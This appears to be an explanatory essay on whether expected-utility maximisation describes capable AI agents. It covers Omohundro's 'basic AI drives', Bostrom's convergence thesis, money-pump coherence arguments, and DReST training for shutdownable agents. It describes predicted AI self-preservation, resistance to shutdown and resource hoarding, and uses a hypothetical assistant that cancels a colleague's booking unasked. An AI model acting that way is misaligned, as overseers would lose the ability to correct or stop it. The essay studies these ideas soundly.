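# Is instrumental rationality an adequate model of how capable AI agents choose means to their ends?

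## What the model claims, and what would make it adequate

Instrumental rationality means choosing actions because they are good means to ends one already has. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of a person who has decided to give up smoking. It is rational for that person to stop buying cigarettes and see less of other smokers, and irrational to do nothing toward quitting. Economists and sociologists have long explained human behavior this way. Since the 2000s, writers on artificial intelligence have used the same idea to reason about AI systems more capable than any that existed at the time.

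The model is roughly that an AI agent has one or more final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, and that everything else it pursues is an instrumental goal, which matters only as a means to a final one. The agent picks whichever available action best serves its final goals. This is usually taken to be the action with the highest expected utility, a measure of how good its possible results are, weighted by their probability. If capable agents choose this way, an observer can predict a good deal about them without knowing their goals. Several well-known arguments that advanced AI will resist shutdown or hoard resources rely on the premise that they do.

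### Reason, passions and values

The model is usually traced to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought people are moved by passions, by which he meant desires and aversions of every strength, including calm ones that people mistake for reason. People use reason to find out what causes what. A merchant, for example, totals his accounts only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Hume therefore wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On this view, a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads the person to choose means that will not achieve the end. In both cases the fault lies in the judgement, and correcting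 the judgement is enough. If Hume is convinced that a fruit tastes bad, he stops longing for it. The ends themselves cannot be criticised, so someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched makes no error of reason.

Hume's position is weaker than the model that descends from it. He thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater, and he observed that people often knowingly act against their interest. Reason, as he describes it in the section, does not require people to maximise anything or to have preferences that are consistent or stable over time. Even the more modest doctrine that practical rationality consists wholly of fitting means to ends may not be his. Philosophers often attribute it to him, as Sylvan notes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, but not everyone agrees.

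In *Economy and Society*, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished instrumental rationality from value rationality. An action is instrumentally rational when the actor uses expectations about how things and other people will behave as means to ends he has calculated. It is value-rational when he acts from a conscious belief that this way of behaving is valuable for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. A witness who refuses to lie under oath, though the lie would save a friend and nobody would find out, acts value-rationally. She has thought about it and has a reason, but the reason isn't about results. Weber added that the more unconditionally people devote themselves to such a value, the less consequences influence them, and the more irrational they look by instrumental standards. Someone who recognises only instrumental rationality can either call the witness irrational or count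 "not lying" among her ends and keep the instrumental model. The second description is always available, and much of the dispute over AI is about what is lost by using it.

### Expected utility and the meeting room

Economists gave means-ends reasoning a mathematical form. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly an agent prefers them. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes *o*, each multiplied by its probability given that action:

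EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest total utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, traces the idea from the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. AI researchers adopted the theory almost unchanged. Naudé quotes the computer scientists Parkes and Wellman describing the field's aim as "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory.

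Take an office assistant built as a language-model agent, meaning a language model run in a loop in which it reads its context, acts through tools and reads the results. Its user tells it to secure a meeting room that a colleague has already booked. The assistant can ask the colleague to swap, which works 70% of the time, or it can cancel her booking without asking, which works 95% of the time. Suppose that getting the room has utility 1, failing to get it has utility 0, and nothing else counts:

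EU(ask) = 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70

EU(cancel) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

The assistant cancels. Now suppose that overriding the colleague also lowers utility by 0.3, whether or not the cancellation secures the room. Asking still scores 0.70, but cancelling drops to 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, so the assistant asks. The choice changes once the penalty exceeds 0.25. A penalty of 0.3 means that the assistant is indifferent between overriding the colleague and having the room for certain, and not overriding them and having a 70% chance of the room. Naudé writes the general case in the same way, subtracting a term for harms to others from the utility of each option, and he calls accounting for unintended consequences a formidable problem.

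Both versions of the assistant apply the same rule to the same probabilities without error, so neither is the better maximiser. They differ only in what their utility functions contain. Knowing that an agent maximises expected utility is therefore not enough to predict the cancelled booking. We must also assume that the colleague's booking counts for little or nothing in its utility function. That assumption is plausible, since people who write down a goal leave things out. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, call expected-utility maximisers "totalitarian" because they sacrifice anything missing from the utility function for the smallest gain in what it does contain.

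### From a theory of choice to predictions about AI

The model moved from economics to forecasts about machines with *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess.

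Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, sets out the argument step by step. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it is built with neural networks or theorem provers. Such a system gains from improving its own software because it benefits from each improvement for its whole future. But a modification that subtly changed its goals would make that future worse by its present goals. The system therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goals are and write them down as a utility function. It also has reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences, since others could exploit them. Omohundro says market competition and natural selection put pressure only on the irrationalities that competitors currently exploit, whereas a system that inspects its own design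 can look for every weakness in advance. In the limit, it becomes an expected-utility maximiser, and the drives follow from that. A chess-playing robot of this kind would guard its utility function against change, resist being switched off because it could not then play chess, and acquire space, time, matter and energy because more of them help with almost any goal. Omohundro says it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". A later post on his website, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that such a system would harden itself physically, keep redundant copies of its data in different places and defend itself against intrusion and manipulation.

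The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into two general theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is roughly instrumental rationality. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, an extremely intelligent system could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its sole goal. Bostrom notes that Hume's separation of belief from desire supports the thesis, but that the thesis can survive without it. Even if some beliefs did motivate on their own, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them. And even if moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, an agent could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

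His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that therefore "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the thesis with a system whose goal is to prove theorems. Even that system could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs.

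Bostrom was more guarded than his reputation suggests. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that people feel and sometimes resist. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, he pointed out, although filing one serves most people's goals. He listed circumstances in which an agent would deliberately change its own final goals, for instance to make a promise credible to a partner who can inspect those goals. He allowed that agents competing with equally powerful rivals might not find expansion worthwhile. He predicted that agents would pursue the convergent values, but he did not claim to predict which actions they would take, since a superintelligence might find methods that no human has thought of.

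Armstrong and colleagues split Omohundro's argument into a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that an AI of generic design could end up with these drives. They regard this as nearly certain, because each step makes the system better at its original goal. The strong claim is that such an AI very likely would, and they found that it relies on assumptions Omohundro's paper had not defended. Bales and colleagues point out that Omohundro and Bostrom also share a more basic assumption, that AI systems will have goals at all and the ability to pursue them.

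### Four claims inside one model

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once the model is in pieces. It combines four claims:

- The agent's preferences are consistent with one another.
- Its ends stay fixed.
- It maximises: among the available actions it takes the best one, not merely one that is good enough.
- It judges means only by how well they serve its ends.

An agent can satisfy some of these and fail others. Consistency is the most abstract, and it allows preferences for anything. The assistant that cancels and the assistant that asks are equally consistent. Bostrom did not rely heavily on consistency. He wrote that agents who don't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or who refuse to bet, lose little by having beliefs that violate the rules of probability, and may save effort.

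The fixity of ends is partly an assumption and partly a conclusion. Omohundro and Bostrom derive it by arguing that an agent judges any proposed change to its goals by its current goals, and that nearly every change scores badly by that measure. This gives the agent a reason to resist, but it does not show that the agent succeeds. Developers can retrain a system that has no control over its training. Whether a new instruction conflicts with the agent's end also depends on what that end was. Suppose the user writes to the office assistant, "Never mind the room." If the assistant's final goal was the room, the message is an obstacle. If its final goal was to do what the user currently wants, the room was an instrumental goal, and the assistant drops it as readily as Hume dropped the fruit. The two assistants may behave identically until the message arrives.

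The claim that agents maximise is false of an agent that accepts any option that is good enough. If an assistant accepts the first plan with at least a 60% chance of success, and asking is the first such plan it considers, it will ask even though cancelling is better by its own estimates. The difference between such an agent and a maximiser grows as the agent becomes able to do more. Bostrom considers a maximiser whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still raise its expected utility slightly by checking the count repeatedly and acquiring more resources for the checks. The modest goal does not restrain it, because a maximiser pursues any further gain, however small. An agent content with 99% confidence would count the paperclips and stop.

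Of the model's claims, Weber's witness denies the one about means. An assistant might follow a rule, "do not cancel other people's bookings without asking", and choose the most effective action among those the rule permits. At the odds given above it asks, as does the assistant that applies a penalty of 0.3 to overriding a colleague. If the chance of a swap falls to 50%, the penalty-weighing assistant cancels, since 0.65 beats 0.50, while the rule-following assistant still asks, and would ask even at 10%.

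The famous predictions rely on the four claims to different degrees. The prediction of unlimited resource acquisition relies on maximisation. The prediction that agents will resist shutdown assumes ends that extend past the moment of shutdown, but not perfectly consistent preferences. It also relies on the claim about means, because an agent that follows a rule to obey stop instructions might switch off even when it sees that staying on would serve its goal. A prediction may therefore still hold after an objection refutes one of the four claims, and a prediction that comes true may confirm fewer of them than it seems to.

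### Three standards of adequacy

"Adequate" can mean that the model correctly describes how an agent ought to choose, correctly describes how the agent works inside, or predicts what the agent does. A model can be adequate in one of these senses but not in another.

The first is a matter for normative philosophy, and it is less settled than the simple formula suggests. Way observes that if taking the means to one of your ends would be wicked, you ought not to take them, however effective they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what a person ought to intend from what would cohere with her other attitudes, so an efficient poisoner can have coherent attitudes while intending what she ought not to. Writing about AI often shifts from this standard to prediction. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) sums up his case as advice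 to a chess player: if being turned off means playing no chess, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This is the same "should" as in "a burglar should wear gloves", which is sound advice but leaves open whether a given burglar wears them. Predicting what a robot will do also requires something that makes it act on the advice. Omohundro proposes self-improvement, while Bostrom proposes intelligence itself, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons. Bostrom says explicitly that he is describing what such systems would do, and he leaves aside whether their behaviour would count as prudent or moral.

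As an account of an agent's inner workings, the model implies that the agent contains something like a utility function and something like a search for the highest-scoring action. A conventional chess program fits that description well, since it looks ahead through legal moves and scores the positions it reaches. But being switched off is not a position on the board, so the search never considers it. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), by a critic at Responsible Intelligent Systems, raises this point against Omohundro, arguing that a program's goals have meaning only within the search space its makers defined. The objection applies to chess programs, but much less to an agent with a web browser and a command line, because nobody has listed that agent's possible actions. Naudé raises a more general difficulty, taken from the economist Herbert Simon. Every real decision-maker has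 limited information and computing power, so none can work out the expected utility of every action open to it, and the model is at best an approximate description of what happens inside an agent.

Economists usually avoid the problem by adopting an as-if reading, on which the agent's behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility, whatever happens inside it. Armstrong and colleagues point out that any sequence of decisions maximises some utility function if the function can be arbitrarily complicated, so this description rules out no behaviour. Even the rule-following assistant fits it. If the penalty for overriding a colleague is above 0.95, cancelling scores below zero, so the assistant asks even when it is unlikely to succeed.

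The model can therefore predict behaviour only if someone settles the utility function before looking at that behaviour. One could watch the office assistant make a series of choices, infer that it gives a weight of 0.3 to not overriding a colleague, and forecast that it will start cancelling when the chance of a swap falls below 65%. That forecast can fail, in which case a defender may raise the weight to 0.96. But then the assistant should also give up its own 70% chance of the room if doing so would stop another assistant from cancelling someone else's booking, which an assistant that merely follows the rule need not do. The defender can revise again and say that only the assistant's own cancellations count. The assistant then cares about what it does as well as what results, and the claim that it judges means only by how well they serve its ends no longer has any content.

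The model shouldn't be expected to make exact forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues compare Omohundro's agent to supply and demand curves, which describe simplified people and are useful even though no real person matches them. A designer could take the simplified agent as a baseline and explain how and why a particular system departs from it. On that view, the model can be adequate for some purposes and not for others, and a fair test compares it with rival models that are about as simple. But an agent's inner workings still matter even if the model only has to fit loosely. An observer who sees two assistants both ask at 70% can't tell that one of them will cancel at 50%, and people most want forecasts for situations that no one has been able to test beforehand, such as a capable agent with a real opportunity to avoid being shut down.

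## Does avoiding sure losses make an agent an expected-utility maximiser?

One argument seems to let us make such forecasts without observing the agent. An agent is exploitable if its preferences would lead it to accept a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. According to the argument, only agents that behave as if they maximise expected utility avoid such losses, and a highly capable agent will avoid them. Omohundro relied on a version of this argument when he predicted that self-improving systems would remove inconsistencies in their preferences before others could exploit them. If the argument works, the consistency claim holds for every sufficiently capable agent, however its developers built it.

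### Four axioms and a representation theorem

The argument starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which concerns preferences between prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of getting the meeting room and a 30% chance of not getting it. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ≻ B when it strictly prefers A. Write *p*A + (1 − *p*)C for a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise. The theorem uses four axioms:

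- Completeness: for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two prospects, even if it turns out to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences line up in an order, as people's heights do.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, such that *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ B ≻ *q*A + (1 − *q*)C. The agent gives up a sure B for a gamble on A if the risk of C is small enough, and keeps B if the risk is large enough.
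- Independence: if A ≻ B, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C for every C and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both options leaves the preference as it was.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. Such a result is called a representation theorem. The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. If an agent prefers a carrot to a banana and a banana to an apple, we can assign the carrot utility 1 and the apple utility 0. The axioms imply that some gamble between the carrot and the apple is exactly as good, for this agent, as a banana for certain. If that gamble gives a 60% chance of the carrot, the banana has utility 0.6.

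The theorem therefore provides a compact way to describe preferences. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many gambles, yet ten numbers are enough to determine the agent's preferences among all of them. But the theorem is not about opponents, trades or losses. To use it to make predictions about AI, someone has to show that an agent loses something by breaking an axiom.

### Paying to go round in a circle

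Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots, and would pay more than a penny for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a banana for the apple and a penny, then a carrot for the banana and a penny, and finally an apple for the carrot and a penny. The agent accepts each offer. It now has its original apple and three pence less, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

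Cyclic preferences like these can arise from ordinary tastes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines someone choosing between coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She prefers less sugar when she can't taste the difference, and she can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there she prefers the sweeter coffee. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

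The fruit trader's scheme works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the offers stop if it declines one. It can reason backwards that if it held the carrot, it would trade it for the apple. Accepting the carrot therefore means ending up with an apple, and it prefers the banana it would already be holding. So it pays a penny for the banana, which it prefers to the original apple even at that price, and declines the carrot. Because of this, philosophers who defend the axioms have looked for pumps that work even on agents who know every offer in advance. Gustafsson argues that pumps can support each of the four axioms, and that agents who maximise expected utility and use foresight are safe even from an infinite series of offers. He is writing about what rationality requires, but the argument about AI depends on how real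 systems will behave.

### Bales's three premises

Bales (2023), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, set out that argument for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he means AI systems at least roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive work. It has three premises:

- Exploitability: for each axiom, an agent that violates it can face a series of trades that leads to a sure loss.
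- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI will behave as if it maximises expected utility helps people make useful predictions about what it will do.

Bales rejects all three as they stand. Citing Gustafsson, he accepts that sure-loss arguments exist for completeness, transitivity and independence, but he finds none for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than accept any risk of C, however tiny, for the sake of A. It will pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or one in a billion. The agent gets something for its penny each time, so it suffers no sure loss, though its behaviour may look foolish. Bales doubts that a capable system would necessarily avoid such behaviour. A system built to promote wellbeing might count the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely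 bad, and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler who promised it infinite value for £100 would still have to convince it that he was telling the truth and that there was no better use for the money.

This gap only weakens the argument a little. Mathematicians have modelled agents that satisfy the other axioms but not continuity. In effect, such an agent maximises one utility function and uses another to break ties. Someone forecasting AI behaviour could use one of those models, or assume continuity to keep things manageable, as Bales suggests.

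Bales's objections to Avoidance are more fundamental. The case for that premise is that developers, and eventually AI systems themselves, will put great effort into making AI more competent, that markets will also select for competence, and that exploitable preferences make an agent less competent. But organisations under heavy competitive pressure tolerate exploitable preferences. Consider a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three options Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies still use majority voting, presumably because nobody exploits such cycles or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, which suggests that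 a richer picture of the world makes consistency harder. He admits that neither point is decisive.

He then argues that an AI gains nothing from becoming immune to money pumps unless someone knows its preferences, controls the goods it has odd preferences about, and wants to cheat it. Even then, immunity protects it only from one unusual kind of cheating. A perfect maximiser of expected utility can still lose to fraudsters who use false information, armies that use threats, and investors who know more about the stock market than it does.

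Making an agent immune to sure losses also has drawbacks. The effort spent on making its preferences consistent could have gone into teaching it finance, which might save it more money. Simon's point about limited computing power also matters, especially for an agent that describes the world in fine detail. Even an agent that only behaves as if it maximises must somehow have solved a problem that would take an infeasible amount of computation. And an AI with circular preferences that designed an immune successor would have to remove one of those preferences. If the AI prefers C to A and its successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the AI considers worse.

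Bales doesn't think computational difficulty settles the matter, because an agent can describe its options coarsely or approximate the maximising choice. So he replaces Avoidance with a weaker claim, that competitive pressure makes AI agents somewhat harder to exploit, mainly in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious danger. This is plausible, but it is least useful for the most important forecasts. An agent may have a real opportunity to avoid shutdown only once or never, so pressure that works through repeated losses will have had little chance to shape what it does then.

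### Any behaviour maximises something

Informativeness fails because, as Armstrong and colleagues had already noticed, any sequence of decisions fits some utility function. Bales shows that this is true even of the agent who loses money to the fruit trader. Suppose the agent values a banana at time 1 more than an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 more than a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 more than a carrot at time 3. These are six different outcomes, so the preferences don't form a circle, and the agent has paid three pence to get the fruit it preferred at each time.

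In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made the point in a fully general form. Take any policy, meaning a rule that says which action an agent takes in each situation. Let *h* be the whole history up to now and *a* an action, and define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then gets the maximum utility at every step, whatever it does. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind. The robot may even contain an excellent model of the world, as long as the model doesn't affect its movements. Nobody can exploit the robot, and it doesn't try to acquire resources or resist being switched off.

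The construction behind the intelligent twitching robot also covers agents that people might want to build. One example is a trading system that copies the most profitable strategy available, except that it makes no trade when the profitable trade would be illegal. It maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to following this rule and 0 to breaking it. It earns less than an unrestrained trader but still can't be money-pumped, because it never makes a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards. So we can't tell from an agent's immunity to sure losses whether it judges its means only by their results.

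The triviality problem also weakens Exploitability. An observer who calls the fruit buyer a victim must assume that an apple now and an apple two trades later count as the same thing to it. That is usually sensible for apples, but it is an assumption about what the agent cares about, and the axioms don't supply it. If we require utility to depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, and not on the history or the agent's own actions, expected-utility theory rules out a good deal of behaviour. But, as Shah argued, the axioms give no reason to expect AI systems to have preferences of that kind, and such preferences leave out much that people care about. Weber's witness, for example, cares whether she lies, as well as about the state of the world after the trial.

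Bales proposes limiting in advance the utility functions and probabilities that an AI might have. One might justify these limits by appealing to current training methods, or to a general tendency of successful systems toward simple goals. For example, if an AI's utility rises without limit with every chess game won, at any time or place, one can start to argue that it will seek resources. But that prediction then rests mostly on the assumption about the AI's goals. Bales therefore suggests that whether an AI fits the expected-utility formula may matter less than whether it is goal-directed in a looser sense and what its goals are. He recommends using expected-utility theory alongside other models, including game theory and informal accounts of goals.

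### The egg and the wedding album

Bales was prepared to grant completeness, but the axiom is disputed. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, responds to the idea that completeness needs no defence because an agent that has to choose between two options will choose one. Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It may be indifferent, in which case any small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer that option. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. Or the agent may have a preferential gap, in which case small improvements make no difference. A person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if someone adds a dollar to the egg. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, and an agent that has one can't be represented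 as maximising expected utility over those options.

The pump against such an agent uses three options: the egg (A), the egg with a dollar less (A−), and the album (B). The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−. It starts with A. A trader offers B in exchange, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A to B. The trader then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar, which would leave the agent with A−. The agent may accept again, since it doesn't prefer B to A−. If it accepts both times, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

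Unlike in the fruit case, where each trade gave the agent something it preferred, the agent's preferences here allow both trades but don't require either, and it can avoid the loss by refusing one of them. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a general policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it then won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album.

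Thornley proves that this policy never forces an agent to act against its own preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turned down A in order to choose later between B and C. Because it looks ahead, it would have done so only if at least one of B and C was no worse than A. Now suppose that B is worse than A, so the policy requires C. This goes against the agent's preferences only if C is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, so both later options are worse than A and the agent would not have turned A down. The same reasoning extends to longer series of choices.

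If this is right, an agent with incomplete preferences could also violate transitivity, independence and continuity without being vulnerable to Gustafsson's money pumps for those axioms. As Thornley points out, those pumps all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley also examined the theorems that writers on AI had cited in support of the argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. The theorems about sure losses from bets constrain only an agent's probabilities, and the one about inferior policies assumes complete and transitive preferences. He traces the mistake to an early paper by Omohundro, who claimed to derive expected-utility maximisation from the absence of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness.

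Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice, which means sticking to an earlier plan even when one would now prefer to depart from it. Thornley's policy is easier to defend than resolute choice usually is, because it applies only where the agent's preferences don't settle the choice. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness still works for his purpose, which is to model behaviour, while Thornley is asking how an AI will actually decide. But the policy also affects behaviour. An agent that follows it may choose either the album or the cheaper egg when offered the two afresh, but only the album if it has already turned down the full egg, so no fixed ranking of the three options predicts both choices.

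### What defenders of the argument reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed the argument after Omohundro, rejected Thornley's conclusion. He wrote that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he will swap them in whichever direction helps complete a pump, and the agent has no grounds for objecting. Avoiding sure losses would then require complete preferences, and the theorem about inferior policies would imply that the agent maximises expected utility. This reply assumes that an agent without a preference will accept every swap, but an agent following Thornley's policy would refuse some. Yudkowsky also argued that it is easy to find things to which the theorems don't apply, since even a rock has no preferences and can't be exploited. He asked instead for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, avoids sure losses and can't be modelled as a maximiser.

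A simple candidate from the discussion is an agent that collects apples and bananas, and prefers one basket to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. It therefore has no preference between three apples with one banana and one apple with three bananas. If it also follows Thornley's policy, nobody can money-pump it, yet it still pursues fruit and accepts any offer of more. Such an agent could be intelligent, but the example doesn't show that anyone will build one or that it would compete well with a maximiser.

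Other critics argued that the policy in effect makes the agent's preferences complete. Once the agent has turned down the egg, it behaves exactly like one that prefers the album to the cheaper egg, and more of its gaps close in this way as it turns down more options. One critic thought that the resulting agent would differ only trivially from a maximiser. Thornley agreed for an agent with a single gap, but replied that agents can have any number of gaps and that many of them together might lead to very different behaviour. He also granted that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding much about how it works, could well end up with something close to a maximiser. He mainly rejects the idea, on which Omohundro's argument depends, that a powerful agent of another kind would later have to become a maximiser to avoid being pumped.

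A different defence starts by assuming that an agent is goal-directed, in the sense that it cares about bringing about certain outcomes. Expected-utility theory then describes how the agent should pursue those outcomes when it is uncertain, and the theorems needn't prove that it has goals. Some defenders add that training justifies the assumption. Developers who use reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding it, mostly reward results. A system that went round in circles would score badly, and training would remove any preference for doing so, just as evolution has left animals that mostly behave as if they rank their desires.

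This argument is better than the one from sure losses alone, and it avoids the triviality problem because the developer's reward settles in advance which outcomes count. But it depends on a premise about training, which could be false of a particular system or true of only some of its behaviour. Researchers can check part of that premise by measuring how consistent real models' preferences are.

### Committees inside an agent

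John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, described how an agent could lack a single utility function and still be safe from money pumps. The agent consists of several subagents, each with its own utility function, and it acts only when none of them objects. Suppose one subagent values only apples, the other values only bananas, and the agent has two of each fruit. The banana subagent would veto a trade for three apples and one banana. If the agent had started with three apples and one banana, the apple subagent would veto the reverse trade. So the agent keeps whichever of the two baskets it starts with, and an observer who doesn't know its history can't predict which one it will keep.

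No series of trades can money-pump such an agent, because every trade it accepts leaves each subagent at least as well off as before. Wentworth's model suggests that a capable agent need not end up with a single utility function. The model also resembles familiar arrangements such as a partnership in which each partner must consent to a sale.

But a committee whose members all have vetoes misses opportunities. Suppose that tomorrow a coin will decide whether the agent is offered three apples for one banana or three bananas for one apple. Whichever offer comes, the subagent that would lose fruit will veto it. If the two subagents agreed today to accept either offer, each would have an even chance of gaining three of its fruit and an even chance of losing one, for an expected gain of one. If they kept to the agreement, the agent would make the same choices as one that maximises the total number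 of apples and bananas. This pressure toward a single utility function is harder to dismiss than the money pump because it comes from gains the agent would otherwise miss and doesn't depend on a clever trader. However, it works only if the subagents can foresee such opportunities and make agreements that hold afterwards.

### Agents trained to have gaps

Thornley has tried to put preferential gaps to use. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley had proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it expects to do better with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it expects to do better that way. A designer who wants an agent that does neither might therefore try to give it no preference between earlier and later shutdown.

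Under the proposal, the agent would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. For example, an agent that collects coins would prefer a long trajectory with three coins to a long one with one coin, but would have no preference between either of these and a short trajectory with two coins. This is the pattern of A, A− and B again, with the long trajectories in place of the two eggs and the short one in place of the album. If the agent were instead indifferent between the long and short trajectories, the prospect of one more coin would be enough to make it interfere with the shutdown button.

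*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a reward function for training such agents, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. It reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. In a simplified version, an agent chooses a short or long trajectory in each of ten rounds and always collects as many coins as that length allows. It earns 1 the first time it chooses a given length, 0.9 the second time, 0.81 the third, and so on. If it chooses the long trajectory every time, it earns about 6.5 in total. An agent with no memory of earlier rounds can't deliberately alternate, so it does best by choosing each length at random with equal probability, which earns about 8.0 on average.

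The researchers score these agents on two measures. The first, which they call neutrality, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

Neutrality = −Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*)

Here P(*l*) is the probability that the agent's trajectory has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0, one that chooses it 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that chooses each half the time scores 1. The other measure, usefulness, compares the coins an agent collects at each length with the most that any policy could expect to collect at that length, and averages the result over the lengths it chooses:

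Usefulness = Σ P(*l*) × (expected coins at length *l*) / (maximum expected coins at length *l*)

Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to move around small grids and found that they became useful and neutral. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to agents based on larger neural networks and to language models. The original version of the paper also described a test, unlike the training tasks, in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Cullen and colleagues reported that DReST training reduced the average probability that the models would do this from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

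A correction to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* was announced on 7 October 2026, because the order in which the options appeared accounted for part of its earlier results with language models. The experiments were repeated with larger models, which saw the options in random order and could reason before answering. The revised *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that four retrained models, Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b, were still neutral and useful in situations that they hadn't met in training. Reinforcement-learning agents trained with DReST scored 11% or 17% higher on usefulness than ordinary agents in unfamiliar tests, depending on the learning algorithm. The earlier figures for the Qwen and Llama models date from before the correction, so they are weak evidence that the training reduces interference with shutdown.

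These experiments show that developers can train small systems to behave as if they had preferential gaps, at least about the length of a trajectory. They don't show that no utility function can describe the systems' behaviour. In the ten-round example, random choice is the policy that maximises expected DReST reward over the whole series, so we can still describe the agent as maximising that reward. But anyone who described it as maximising coins would wrongly predict that it always chooses the longer trajectory.

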